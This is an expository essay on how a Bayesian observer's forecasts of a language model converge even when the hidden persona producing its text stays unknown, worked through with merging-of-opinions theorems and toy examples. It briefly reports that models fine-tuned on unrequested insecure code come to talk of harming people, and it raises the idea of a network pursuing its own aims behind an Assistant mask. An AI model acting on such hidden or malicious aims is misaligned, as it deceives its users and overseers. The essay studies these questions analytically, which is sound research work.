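# Merging of opinions and hidden personas: when forecasts of a language model converge without revealing which persona produces the text

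## What is a hidden persona, and what does an observer forecast?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots produce their replies this way.

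Developers build such a network in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust it until it predicts a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network needs some model of the many people in that text to predict it well. In one of their examples, a pre-trained network completed a short story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has been after the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict that text, a network needs some representation of what Linda does not know and what David wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate in this way "personas".

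The idea appeared before the name, in *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), which compares the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern rocks and animals, and an animal can have a goal although the laws have none. Likewise, one network can continue the speech of a hero or a villain, and neither character is the network. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. The essay also notes that the text so far usually leaves much of what determines the next word unknown. This matters for forecasting because, for example, two quite different speakers can begin with the same sentence.

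In the second stage, post-training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the Assistant's replies when they are helpful and accurate. A pre-trained network can already play the Assistant to some extent. Researchers first got it to do this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. According to the persona selection model, the network still plays characters after post-training, which refines one of them, the Assistant, and people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character.

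Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. They describe two extreme views. In one, the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant only as a mask. In the other, the network has no aims and runs the Assistant as an operating system would. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, adds that the explanation may fit future models less well, because post-training grew substantially during 2025 and longer post-training may leave models less persona-like.

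### A persona as a rule

Someone who only wants to forecast a model's outputs can leave most of this open. In exchange $t$, the model receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message, and returns an output $y_t$. The history $h_t$ is the list of all earlier inputs and outputs. A persona is then a rule that gives the probability of each next output for every history and input, written $p_k(y \mid h, x)$ for persona $k$. Two personas are different if their rules differ anywhere, even if only on one input that nobody ever sends.

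This formal definition of a persona is less demanding than the usual one. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) criticise the word's vagueness in research on language models and define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, but their values must stay the same. The formal definition doesn't require this, so a rule that gives a courteous reply to every input except one, and a vicious reply to that one for no reason, still counts as a persona. (Whether real models are likely to contain such incoherent rules is a separate question, and an argument about generalisation depends on the answer.) Under both definitions, persona and situation together predict behaviour.

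The thin definition also makes the dispute about masks and operating systems irrelevant to forecasting. If a network with aims of its own uses the Assistant as a mask, the network and mask together still assign a probability to each output in each situation, and that assignment is the persona.

### The mixture forecast

The observer sees the model's inputs and outputs but not which persona produces the outputs. The observer starts with a list of candidate personas and gives each a prior weight $w_k$, the probability that this persona is the true one. The weights sum to one.

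After some exchanges the observer can work out how probable each candidate made the outputs that came. This is the candidate's likelihood, a product with one factor for each past output:

$$\ell_k(h_t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} p_k(y_s \mid h_s, x_s)$$

Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior weights. It multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they again sum to one:

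$$w_k(h_t) = \frac{w_k\,\ell_k(h_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(h_t)}$$

The mixture forecast of the next output averages the candidates' predictions, each counted according to its posterior weight:

$$m(y \mid h_t, x_t) = \sum_k w_k(h_t)\,p_k(y \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The probabilities of the inputs do not appear because they cancel. Whoever sends the inputs may choose them based on the history but does not know the persona, so these probabilities are the same factor for every candidate persona.

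Each new output $y$ multiplies the weight of persona $k$ by $p_k(y \mid h_t, x_t)/m(y \mid h_t, x_t)$. A persona gains weight when it gave the output a higher probability than the mixture did. If all the personas gave the output the same probability, the weights don't change, however many such outputs arrive.

The smallest useful example has two personas and an input that never changes. Persona L always outputs A. Persona W outputs A or B with equal chance, whatever came before. Each has prior weight 1/2. (The same pair has served in arguments over whether chatbots drift into a bad persona.)

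After $n$ outputs, all of them A, the likelihood of L is 1 and the likelihood of W is $1/2^n$. The equal priors cancel, and W's posterior weight is

$$\frac{1/2^n}{1 + 1/2^n} = \frac{1}{1+2^n}$$

Only W ever outputs B, and does so half the time, so the forecast of B is half of W's weight.

| Outputs so far, all A | Posterior weight of W | Forecast of B next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
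| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 |

Each A roughly halves W's weight once that weight is small, but never brings it to zero. A single B brings L's weight to zero, because B has probability zero under L. The forecast of B then jumps to 1/2 and stays there.

### Beliefs about the model, and the model's own prediction

Some papers on language models use nearly the same formula, but the weights mean something different. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, write the model's own distribution over answers as a mixture of persona distributions, each weighted by the persona's probability given the prompt. *R$^2$A* (2026) has a version with a continuous persona state, in which the task and a description of the persona select a state that then shapes the whole output. In both papers, the weights are properties of the network and measure how strongly a prompt has called up each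 persona. An outside observer's weights are beliefs about the network, so an observer with a different prior would hold different ones.

The two kinds of weight also differ in how they can be checked. The observer picks the prior and does the arithmetic, so the observer's mixture is exact by construction, even if the list of candidates is poor. It is a hypothesis that the network itself contains persona weights and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model has no known prior over personas, so there is no correct posterior to compare it with. In that paper's experiment, the context was a list of first-person statements from one persona, and the researchers estimated from the network's internal state how far it had moved towards that persona. The final coefficient averaged 0.96 over three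 personas, where 1 would mean the network had moved all the way.

Choi and Li asked a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, whether it would say various statements. Across 99 personas, its yes-or-no answers matched the target persona 65.5% of the time. This rose to 88.1% when they put three example statements before each question, choosing those with the highest ratio of likelihood under the persona to likelihood under the original model. Bayes' rule multiplies a persona's weight by this same ratio. But three random examples already gave 79.7%, so most of the gain came from having examples at all. A few lines of context do move a model between characters, but these results don't establish that it follows Bayes' rule in doing so.

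Marks and colleagues extend the picture to training. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can end up talking of harming people, but this broad change does not appear if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. A malicious character is much more likely than a helpful one to write vulnerabilities nobody requested, so training on them shifts weight toward the malicious character. When the request asks for insecure code, a helpful character will write it too, so the likelihood ratio between the two characters stays near one and little weight moves. Training does not literally compute Bayes' rule, and this account came after the results it explains, so it is best treated as an interpretation of them.

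From outside, it can be impossible to tell whether the network mixes the personas or only the observer's forecast does. Suppose one model tosses a fair coin at the start, becomes L or W, and stays that way. A second model never chooses between them, but draws each output from the mixture forecast and updates the weights as it goes. The first outputs A twice with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. The second outputs A with probability 3/4 and then A again with probability 5/6, which also gives 5/8. The two models assign the same probability to every sequence of any length. By the formal definition, the second model has a single persona, whose rule is the mixture. The classical theorems on convergence concern an observer's beliefs, so they apply whether or not anything inside the network resembles a posterior weight.

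### Accurate forecasts and known personas

Total variation distance measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. It is the largest difference between the forecast probability and the true probability of any one event. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) first defines this distance for events that concern only the next $k$ outputs. The distance cannot fall as $k$ grows and never exceeds one, so it approaches a limit, which is the distance over the whole future.

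Suppose that L is producing the text and the observer has seen ten A's. The next output is B with probability 0 under L and 1/2050 under the mixture, so the one-step distance is 1/2050. Over the next $k$ outputs, the two forecasts differ most on the event "at least one B". This event has probability 0 under L and W's weight times $1 - 1/2^k$ under the mixture, so the distance approaches W's weight, 1/1025, as $k$ grows. Both distances shrink towards zero as more A's arrive.

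The observer cannot compute these distances, because that requires knowing the true persona. If W is the true persona, it may output ten A's in a row, with probability 1/1024. In that case the observer will hold the same weights as before and forecast B with probability 1/2050, although the true probability is 1/2.

The observed path is the sequence of inputs and outputs that occurs, here ten repetitions of one input, each answered with A. Any other history, such as one containing a B, is off the observed path. L never produces a B, but its rule also covers histories that contain one. If somebody edited a B into the transcript, L would still output A, whereas the observer would attribute the B to W and expect another B with probability 1/2. The observer's forecasts therefore become as accurate as one likes on the observed path, while a forecast off it stays badly wrong.

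Identification means that the posterior weight of the true persona tends to one. If L produces the text, its weight is 1024/1025 after ten A's and keeps rising toward one. If W produces the text, a B eventually appears with probability one, and W's weight is one from then on. In both cases, the observer's forecasts become accurate and the observer identifies the true persona.

But L and W are easy to tell apart because they disagree about every output. Real candidates might agree on nearly everything that users ask. Must the observer know the persona in order to forecast it? The best-known theorem on merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, does not require the forecaster to find out which rule produced the data. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it, the theorem involves only two probability distributions, the true one and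 the forecaster's, and gives a condition under which the distance between them goes to zero.

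## When do a Bayesian observer's forecasts converge?

Blackwell and Dubins compared two sets of probabilities for the same infinite sequence of observations. With a language model, the sequence consists of the inputs and outputs of every exchange, past and future. Suppose the observer knows the input process (the rule that determines which inputs the model receives) and is unsure only about the persona. Each candidate persona then determines a probability for every event about the sequence, including events that no finite transcript could confirm, such as "the model never outputs B".

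Write $P(A)$ for the probability of an event $A$ under the true persona. Write $M(A)$ for its probability under the observer's mixture, before any output arrives:

$$M(A)=\sum_k w_k\,P_k(A)$$

After $n$ exchanges with history $h$, the total variation distance between the true forecast of the whole future and the observer's is

$$d_n=\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A\mid h)-M(A\mid h)\bigr|$$

where "sup" means the largest difference over all events.

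The theorem has one condition, absolute continuity. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$ if every event $A$ with $M(A)=0$ also has $P(A)=0$, so anything the observer rules out has no chance of happening. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, gives a version in which $d_n\to 0$ with $P$-probability one if $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$. This is strong merging because $d_n$ covers every event in the rest of the sequence.

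The "probability one" here is measured under the true persona's distribution, so the forecasts converge along almost every sequence that this persona could produce. The theorem does not cover sequences that only other personas would produce.

This matters when the theorem is used to compare two observers with different priors. Suppose one observer is certain that the model is L, which always outputs A, and another is undecided, giving probability 1/2 each to L and the random W. The certain observer rules out everything the undecided observer rules out, so the theorem applies with the certain observer's probabilities as $P$. The certain observer therefore gives probability 1 to their forecasts merging. The undecided observer gives it only 1/2, because W would eventually output a B, and after that only the certain observer would still expect nothing but A's. Both observers can be sure that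 their forecasts will merge only if absolute continuity holds in both directions. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this as agreement on which events are possible.

### A positive prior weight is enough

Absolute continuity sounds hard to check, since it concerns every event in an infinite future. But there is a simple way to guarantee it. Let $w$ be the observer's prior weight on the true persona. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is $w\,P(A)$, so

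$$M(A)\;\ge\;w\,P(A)\quad\text{for every event }A$$

If $M(A)=0$, then $P(A)=0$ for any weight $w>0$, however small. If the weight is one in a million, for example, the observer assigns a probability of at least one in a million to any event that is certain under the true persona. Game theorists call this positive weight a grain of truth.

The other candidates on the list can be arbitrarily implausible, and there can be infinitely many of them, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable list). Hutter (2009) points out in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that the result for such a list does not require independence, ergodicity, stationarity or identifiability.

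Many other convergence theorems in statistics need some of these assumptions, and a chatbot violates most of them. Independence means that an output does not depend on what came before, which is false of any conversation. Stationarity means that the statistical pattern stays the same over time. Hutter notes that it fails whenever the environment contains something that is still learning. A user who is getting better at writing prompts is an example. Ergodicity rules out irreversible turns, where one early event changes everything that follows. Identifiability means that enough data always singles out one candidate. The theorem does not need this either, so two personas on the list may give the same probabilities to everything that ever occurs.

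Hutter proves that strong merging also holds if the observer forecasts at each step with only the persona that currently has the highest posterior weight, instead of averaging over the personas. The proof again assumes that the true persona is on the list.

### Why the forecasts converge

The proof follows a single number, the ratio between the probability that the true persona gave to the history so far and the probability that the observer gave to it:

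$$Z_n=\frac{P(h)}{M(h)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the true persona is $w\,Z_n$. The ratio $Z_n$ is therefore this weight divided by its starting value $w$, so it can never exceed $1/w$. The observer cannot compute the ratio or the distance, but the proof doesn't require that.

The first step is to show that the observer expects no change in the ratio on average. Let $e$ be a possible next exchange. The observer gives it the probability $M(he)/M(h)$, where $he$ is the history with $e$ added, and if it occurs, the ratio becomes $P(he)/M(he)$. Averaging over all possible exchanges gives

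$$\sum_e \frac{M(he)}{M(h)}\cdot\frac{P(he)}{M(he)}=\frac{\sum_e P(he)}{M(h)}=\frac{P(h)}{M(h)}=Z_n$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, let L be the true persona and let L and W have equal prior weights. The ratio starts at 1. The observer gives probability 3/4 to A, which would raise the ratio to 4/3, and probability 1/4 to B, which would lower it to 0. The ratio's expected next value is therefore 1, equal to its present value.

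Next, the ratio converges, because Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. (Roughly, if it kept rising and falling between two levels forever, a gambler could keep buying low and selling high, and make an unlimited profit in a fair game.) This probability is the observer's, since the averaging used the observer's forecasts. The sequences on which the ratio fails to converge therefore have probability zero for the observer and, by absolute continuity, under the true persona too.

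The limit, $Z_\infty$, is also positive on almost every sequence that the true persona produces. Absolute continuity makes it possible to recover the true probability of any event $A$ from the observer's probabilities, by averaging $Z_\infty$ over the sequences in $A$ and counting the sequences outside $A$ as zero:

$$P(A)=\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[Z_\infty\,\mathbf 1_A\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the observer's expectation, and $\mathbf 1_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. If $A$ is the event that the limit is zero, the right-hand side is an average of zeros, so $P(A)=0$. With probability one, then, the posterior weight of the true persona does not approach zero, though the proof does not require it to approach one.

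The same conversion works after any history, except that one must divide by the present ratio:

$$P(A\mid h)-M(A\mid h)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[(Z_\infty-Z_n)\,\mathbf 1_A\mid h\bigr]}{Z_n}$$

The difference is largest when $A$ is the event that the ratio ends above its present value. The expected rises and the expected falls cancel out, so each of them is half of the expected absolute change. This gives

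$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\,|Z_\infty-Z_n|\;\big|\;h\,\bigr]}{2\,Z_n}$$

The distance between the forecasts is therefore how much the observer still expects the ratio to change, divided by twice the ratio's present value. An observer who expects the true persona's weight to hardly change again already forecasts about as well as someone who knows the persona.

The formula agrees with the earlier example. After ten A's from L, the ratio is 2048/1025. With probability 1024/1025 no B ever comes, and the ratio rises to 2. With probability 1/1025 the persona is W, and the ratio will fall to 0. The expected size of the change is 4096/1025². Dividing this by twice the present ratio gives 1/1025, which is both W's posterior weight and the whole-future distance found before.

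We still need to show that the expected change goes to zero. This doesn't follow just from the ratio settling, because the observer might keep expecting a large change that never comes. Let $G_m$ be the largest gap between the ratio and its limit at any time from $m$ onwards. On the actual sequence, we can make $G_m$ as small as we like by choosing $m$ late enough. The full sequence determines $G_m$, and $G_m$ cannot exceed $1/w$, so by a theorem of Paul Lévy, the observer's expectation of $G_m$ converges to its actual value as the evidence comes in. The observer therefore eventually expects a change no larger than roughly $G_m$. Since this holds for every $m$, the top of the fraction goes to zero. The bottom approaches a positive number, so $d_n\to 0$.

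(Absolute continuity can hold without a positive weight on the true persona. The ratio may then have no upper limit, and QuantEcon deals with this by cutting the ratio off at a high level and treating the excess separately.)

An observation can increase the average distance, making forecasts worse, even for an observer who meets the theorem's condition. One of QuantEcon's examples has five possible worlds. The observer gives each a probability of 1/5, while the true probabilities are 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the distance is 0.2. The first observation reveals only whether the actual world is one of the first two or one of the last three. After it, the distance averages 0.233 under the true probabilities. A second observation reveals the world, and the distance drops to zero.

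### Without absolute continuity

Absolute continuity is also nearly necessary. Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, proved the converse of the theorem. Suppose some event has probability zero for the observer but positive probability under the true persona. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the observer keeps giving the event probability zero. If the event is true of the sequence, the probability given by a forecaster who knows the persona approaches one as the evidence comes in, so the distance between the two forecasts also goes to one.

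Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove a similar result for a looser kind of merging, in which the distance only has to become small with high probability. They call absolute continuity "(essentially) necessary", and their proof assumes that the observer gives every finite history a positive probability. The result needs some such assumption because Bayes' rule gives no forecast after a history of probability zero, so the observer could then adopt any forecast, including the right one.

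What happens when the condition holds only in part? Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, answer this by splitting the true probabilities into two pieces:

$$P=\delta\,P^a+(1-\delta)\,P^s$$

The piece $P^a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$, and the piece $P^s$ is concentrated on an event to which the observer gives probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart prove that if the observer gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur, then $d_n$ goes to 0 with $P$-probability $\delta$ and to 1 with $P$-probability $1-\delta$. The distance therefore can't settle at a value in between, such as 0.6, or swing back and forth forever.

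For example, suppose the model tosses a fair coin at the start and then remains L or W for good, while the observer's list contains only W. Every finite string of A's and B's has positive probability under W, so no transcript can rule W out. If the coin picks W, a B soon appears, and from then on the observer's forecast is exactly right. If it picks L, the observer sees an endless run of A's and still forecasts B with probability 1/2 each time. In this example, $\delta$ is 1/2.

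A more ordinary failure occurs when the true persona is missing from the list and no candidate behaves quite like it. Suppose the true persona outputs A with probability 0.6 every time, and the list contains only two personas, which output A with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. The weight of the 0.5 persona goes to one because, in the long run, it gives the text a higher likelihood than the 0.9 persona does. The forecast therefore converges to 0.5 and stays wrong by 0.1. A posterior that has settled on a single persona is thus no evidence that the list contained the right one.

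Nielsen and Stewart use their result to dispute the idea that rational people who share evidence must come to agree. They argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, because nobody has said which probabilities a rational person's beliefs should be absolutely continuous with respect to, and no single distribution could serve for everyone when the space of possibilities is large enough. They also doubt that real communities start out with as much agreement as absolute continuity requires. Miller and Sanchirico found that priors picked at random almost surely never merge, even in their forecasts of the next observation.

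I think this objection has less force for an observer of one model than for a society of disagreeing people. The observer claims only that the true persona, or at least a mixture that covers it, is on the list, not that every rational person must share the prior. This is still a substantive claim about the model. Bayes' rule doesn't support it, and a finite transcript cannot prove it, as the case of the observer with only W on the list shows.

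The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preferences do not imply countable additivity. Pomatto and colleagues give an example of people who satisfy the axioms and start with compatible opinions, yet disagree forever. The mixture forecast does not have this problem, because a weighted average of the personas' probabilities is countably additive.

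### The next flip and the whole future

Strong merging is demanding because it also covers events that no finite number of outputs can settle. An observer who cares only about the next reply, or the next hundred, needs only weak merging, in which forecasts of any fixed number of upcoming outputs converge. Weak merging can occur without absolute continuity.

QuantEcon has a good example with two observers of a coin. They don't know its bias, meaning the probability of heads, and each of them has a Beta distribution as a prior. This is a standard family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, an observer with the prior Beta($a$, $b$) forecasts heads on the next flip with probability

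$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

as though $a$ heads and $b$ tails had already come up before the first flip. The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8), which gives heads a probability of 1/9 at the start. The optimist's is Beta(8, 1), which gives 8/9.

QuantEcon simulated 600 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65, and 386 came up heads. After these flips, the sceptic forecasts heads on the next flip with probability 0.635 and the optimist with 0.647, a difference of 7/609, or about 0.011. But their forecasts of the whole future still differ by 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start.

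The whole-future gap is larger because it includes events about the long run. One such event is that the fraction of heads over infinitely many flips is above about 0.64. Each observer's posterior for the bias is by now a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The centres of the two curves are 0.011 apart, which barely affects the forecast for a single flip but is more than half a standard deviation. The optimist therefore gives the event a probability of about 0.615 and the sceptic about 0.385, and the difference between them is the whole-future gap of 0.23.

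With more flips, this gap goes to zero as well, so the two observers merge strongly with each other. Neither of them merges strongly with the coin:

| After 600 flips | Gap on the next flip | Gap on the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic and optimist | 0.011 | 0.23 |
| Sceptic and the true coin | 0.015 | 1 |
| Optimist and the true coin | 0.003 | 1 |

The 1's come from the event that the long-run fraction of heads is exactly 0.65. This event has probability one under the true coin but probability zero for both observers, because a continuous prior spreads its weight over all the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives none to any single number. Both observers still give it probability zero after any number of flips. Even so, each observer's probability of heads on the next flip converges to 0.65, and their forecasts for any fixed number of future flips converge to the true probabilities.

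So the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to this coin, even though the forecasts of its next flips become accurate. QuantEcon instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to explain why the observers agree: both posteriors approach the same bell curve as the flips accumulate. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem would apply if the bias were first drawn at random from the sceptic's prior. Then the sceptic's probabilities would be the true ones, and the optimist's forecasts would merge with them.

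Every short-term forecast can become right while the long-term one stays as wrong as possible, because small errors can add up. In another QuantEcon example, two people forecast a series of independent measurements, using normal distributions with the same spread. One expects an average of 0 for every measurement, and the other expects an average of $\mu_m$ for measurement number $m$. If $\mu_m=2/m$, the whole-future distance is 0.08 after 100 measurements and keeps falling to zero. If $\mu_m=2/\sqrt m$, the distance for the next measurement alone is about 0.08 at that point and also falls to zero, but the whole-future distance stays at 1. This is because the squares of the gaps between the two averages have a finite sum for $2/m$ but an infinite sum for $2/\sqrt m$, and when the sum is infinite, the small gaps together provide enough information to tell the two forecasts apart with certainty.

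Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a still weaker notion called almost weak merging, which also concerns the near future and can hold without absolute continuity. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves that weak merging does imply absolute continuity if it happens fast enough.

### A continuum of personas

Personas may differ by degrees, as coins differ in bias. One chatbot character could be slightly more formal than another, or slightly more likely to flatter the user. A natural prior over such characters is continuous, so the true persona has a prior probability of zero.

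Take all the personas that output B with some fixed probability $\theta$, whatever came before, and A otherwise. L is the persona with $\theta=0$, and W is the one with $\theta=1/2$. Suppose that L is the true persona and that the observer's prior is uniform, so that all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 count equally. After $n$ outputs, all of them A, the observer's forecast of a B on the next output is $1/(n+2)$. This goes to zero, as it should. The forecast of at least one B in the next $k$ outputs is

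$$\frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

which also goes to zero for any fixed $k$, so there is weak merging. But for a fixed $n$ it goes to one as $k$ grows. After a thousand A's, the observer gives a probability of about 1/1000 to a B next, about 1/2 to a B somewhere in the next thousand outputs, and 1 to a B at some point. The true probability is zero in all three cases. However long the record of A's, this observer remains certain that a B will come.

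The observer can fix this by giving L its own positive weight. If L gets 1% of the prior and the uniform distribution gets the remaining 99%, then after a thousand A's, L's posterior weight is about 0.91 and the probability that a B ever appears is about 0.09. This probability keeps falling towards zero as more A's arrive, so the forecasts now merge strongly. Whether the observer can become confident that something will never happen thus depends on whether the prior gives positive weight to a persona that never does it.

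Weak merging isn't guaranteed for every continuum either. The coin is an easy case because one number describes it completely. Doob proved that if the members of a family can be distinguished using the data, the posterior concentrates on the true member, except possibly when that member belongs to a set with prior probability zero. This exception can matter in families with infinitely many parameters. QuantEcon cites 1986 work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who found that in such families the posterior can fail to concentrate on the truth even when the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it. A rule that gives a probability for every history and input is at least as complicated as the members of those families.

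Hutter considers the need for a countable list the most severe restriction on his result. He suggests several workarounds, including listing only parameter values that a computer program could calculate, or treating the average over a continuous family as a single candidate. The second option gives strong merging if the truth is the average itself, but not if the truth is one particular member of the family, as in the coin example.

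Each parameter of an actual language model is stored with a fixed number of bits, so a given architecture allows only finitely many networks. If the architecture and the software that runs it are known, an observer could put all of these networks on the list with equal weight, and the true persona would be among them. With eight billion parameters of 16 bits each, each network's weight would be $2^{-128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem still applies, since it requires only a positive weight, but it gives no limit on how long the forecasts take to become good.

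## How can forecasts converge while the persona stays unknown?

Suppose the observer's list contains only two personas, the true one, $P$, and a rival, $Q$. After a history $h$, the rival has posterior weight $w_Q(h)$ and the true persona has the rest. The mixture forecast of a future event $A$ is then

$$M(A\mid h)=\bigl(1-w_Q(h)\bigr)\,P(A\mid h)+w_Q(h)\,Q(A\mid h)$$

Subtracting this from the true probability gives

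$$P(A\mid h)-M(A\mid h)=w_Q(h)\,\bigl[P(A\mid h)-Q(A\mid h)\bigr]$$

The weight is the same for every event, so the forecast is worst on the event that the two personas disagree about most. Let $D_n$ be the total variation distance between the two personas' forecasts of the whole future. The observer's error is then

$$d_n=w_Q(h)\,D_n$$

The error equals the weight on the wrong persona times $D_n$, the distance between the two personas' forecasts of all future output. In the earlier example, the error equalled W's weight because L and W stay at distance 1 through any run of A's. The same equation holds for the next output alone if we replace $D_n$ with the distance between the personas' forecasts of that output.

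The Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that $d_n$ goes to zero on almost every sequence that the true persona can produce. The true persona's weight converges, so the rival's weight, which is one minus that weight, converges too. If the rival's weight goes to zero, the observer identifies the true persona. If its limit is positive, $D_n$ must go to zero, so the two personas' probabilities for everything still ahead converge. The observer then remains unsure which persona is producing the text, but this uncertainty no longer affects the forecasts.

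Nielsen and Stewart's result, applied to $P$ and $Q$, implies that the distance between two personas goes to either 0 or 1, unless the record has already ruled out the rival. So a rival that keeps some of its weight can't stay somewhat different from the other persona.

### More than two personas

The errors of several rivals can cancel. Suppose the true persona outputs B with probability 0.5 every time, and two rivals with equal priors output it with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. After equal numbers of A's and B's, the rivals have equal weights, so their mixture gives B a probability of 0.5. This forecast is correct even though both rivals are wrong. The error appears only in forecasts of more than one output. The next two outputs match with probability 0.5 under the true persona but 0.52 under each rival.

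We can still deal with the rivals one at a time. A second observer could list only the true persona and one rival, with their prior weights in the same proportion as on the full list. The theorem applies to this observer too, so the rival's weight times its distance from the true persona goes to zero. The rival's weight on the full list is no larger, because more personas share the total, so the product goes to zero there as well.

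Each rival on the list therefore either loses its weight or comes to predict the same future text as the true persona. The observer may be left with several personas that make the same predictions, and never learn which of them produces the text.

### Two coins that differ once

Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) give a simple example in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability. On the first toss, one coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. From the second toss on, both coins are fair.

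Before the first toss, the observer gives each coin a weight of 1/2, and the coins' futures are 1/3 apart, so the error is 1/6. If the toss comes up heads, the weight of the coin that favours heads rises to

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}=\frac23$$

If it comes up tails, this weight falls to 1/3. Every later toss has the same probability under both coins, so the weights never change after that. The distance between the coins' futures and the error are now both zero.

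With probability 1/3, the first toss points to the wrong coin. The observer then favours the wrong coin by two to one forever, yet forecasts every later toss as well as someone who knows which coin it is. The same would happen with two chatbot personas that differ only in their opening message.

### A difference that fades

The coins stop differing after one toss, but two personas can differ at every step and still never be told apart for certain. Persona F (for fast-fading) outputs B at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, whatever came before, and A otherwise. That probability is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. Persona L always outputs A. Each persona has prior weight 1/2.

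The probability that F outputs $n$ A's in a row is a product in which most terms cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}=\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

This approaches 1/2, so F has an even chance of never outputting a B at all. Since L outputs $n$ A's with probability 1, F's posterior weight after them is

$$w_F=\frac{\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}}{1+\frac{n+2}{2(n+1)}}=\frac{n+2}{3n+4}$$

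which tends to 1/3. No number of A's brings it any lower.

The futures of L and F differ most on the event that a B still comes. Its probability is zero under L. Under F, the probability of $n$ A's followed by A's forever is 1/2, so the probability that a B still comes after $n$ A's is

$$D_n=1-\frac{1/2}{(n+2)/(2(n+1))}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If L is the true persona, the error is the product of the weight and the distance:

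$$d_n=\frac{n+2}{3n+4}\cdot\frac{1}{n+2}=\frac{1}{3n+4}$$

We now replace F with persona S (for slow-fading), which outputs B at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its first $n$ outputs are all A with probability $1/(n+1)$, so its weight after those outputs is $1/(n+2)$, which tends to zero. The distance between L and S stays at 1, because S is certain to output a B eventually, however long it has gone without one.

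| A's so far | Weight of F | Error with F as rival | Weight of S | Error with S as rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.0033 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.00033 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The error falls at a similar pace whether the rival is S or F. If the rival is S, the error falls because the observer learns that the persona is L. The observer never learns this if the rival is F, but the forecasts still converge because F produces B less and less often.

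If F is the true persona, then with probability 1/2 it outputs a B at some point, and L's weight drops to zero. Otherwise it outputs A's forever, and the observer's weight on L approaches 2/3. The observer then favors the wrong persona, but the forecasts still converge to the true ones.

### Where the boundary lies

F and S differ in whether their probabilities of a B have a finite sum. The sum, which is also the expected number of B's, is about 0.64 for F and infinite for S.

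The same test works for any persona that outputs B at step $t$ with some probability $q_t$ below 1, whatever came before. If the $q_t$ have a finite sum, those after some step add up to less than 1/2. The probability of a B after that step is at most this sum, so the persona has a better than even chance of producing only A's from then on. It also has a positive chance of producing only A's in the finitely many steps up to that point. The persona therefore has a positive probability of producing A's forever, and it keeps some weight however many A's arrive.

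If the sum is infinite, the probability of endless A's is zero. This follows because $1-q\le e^{-q}$, so the probability of $n$ A's in a row is at most

$$e^{-(q_1+\dots+q_n)}$$

which goes to zero as the sum grows.

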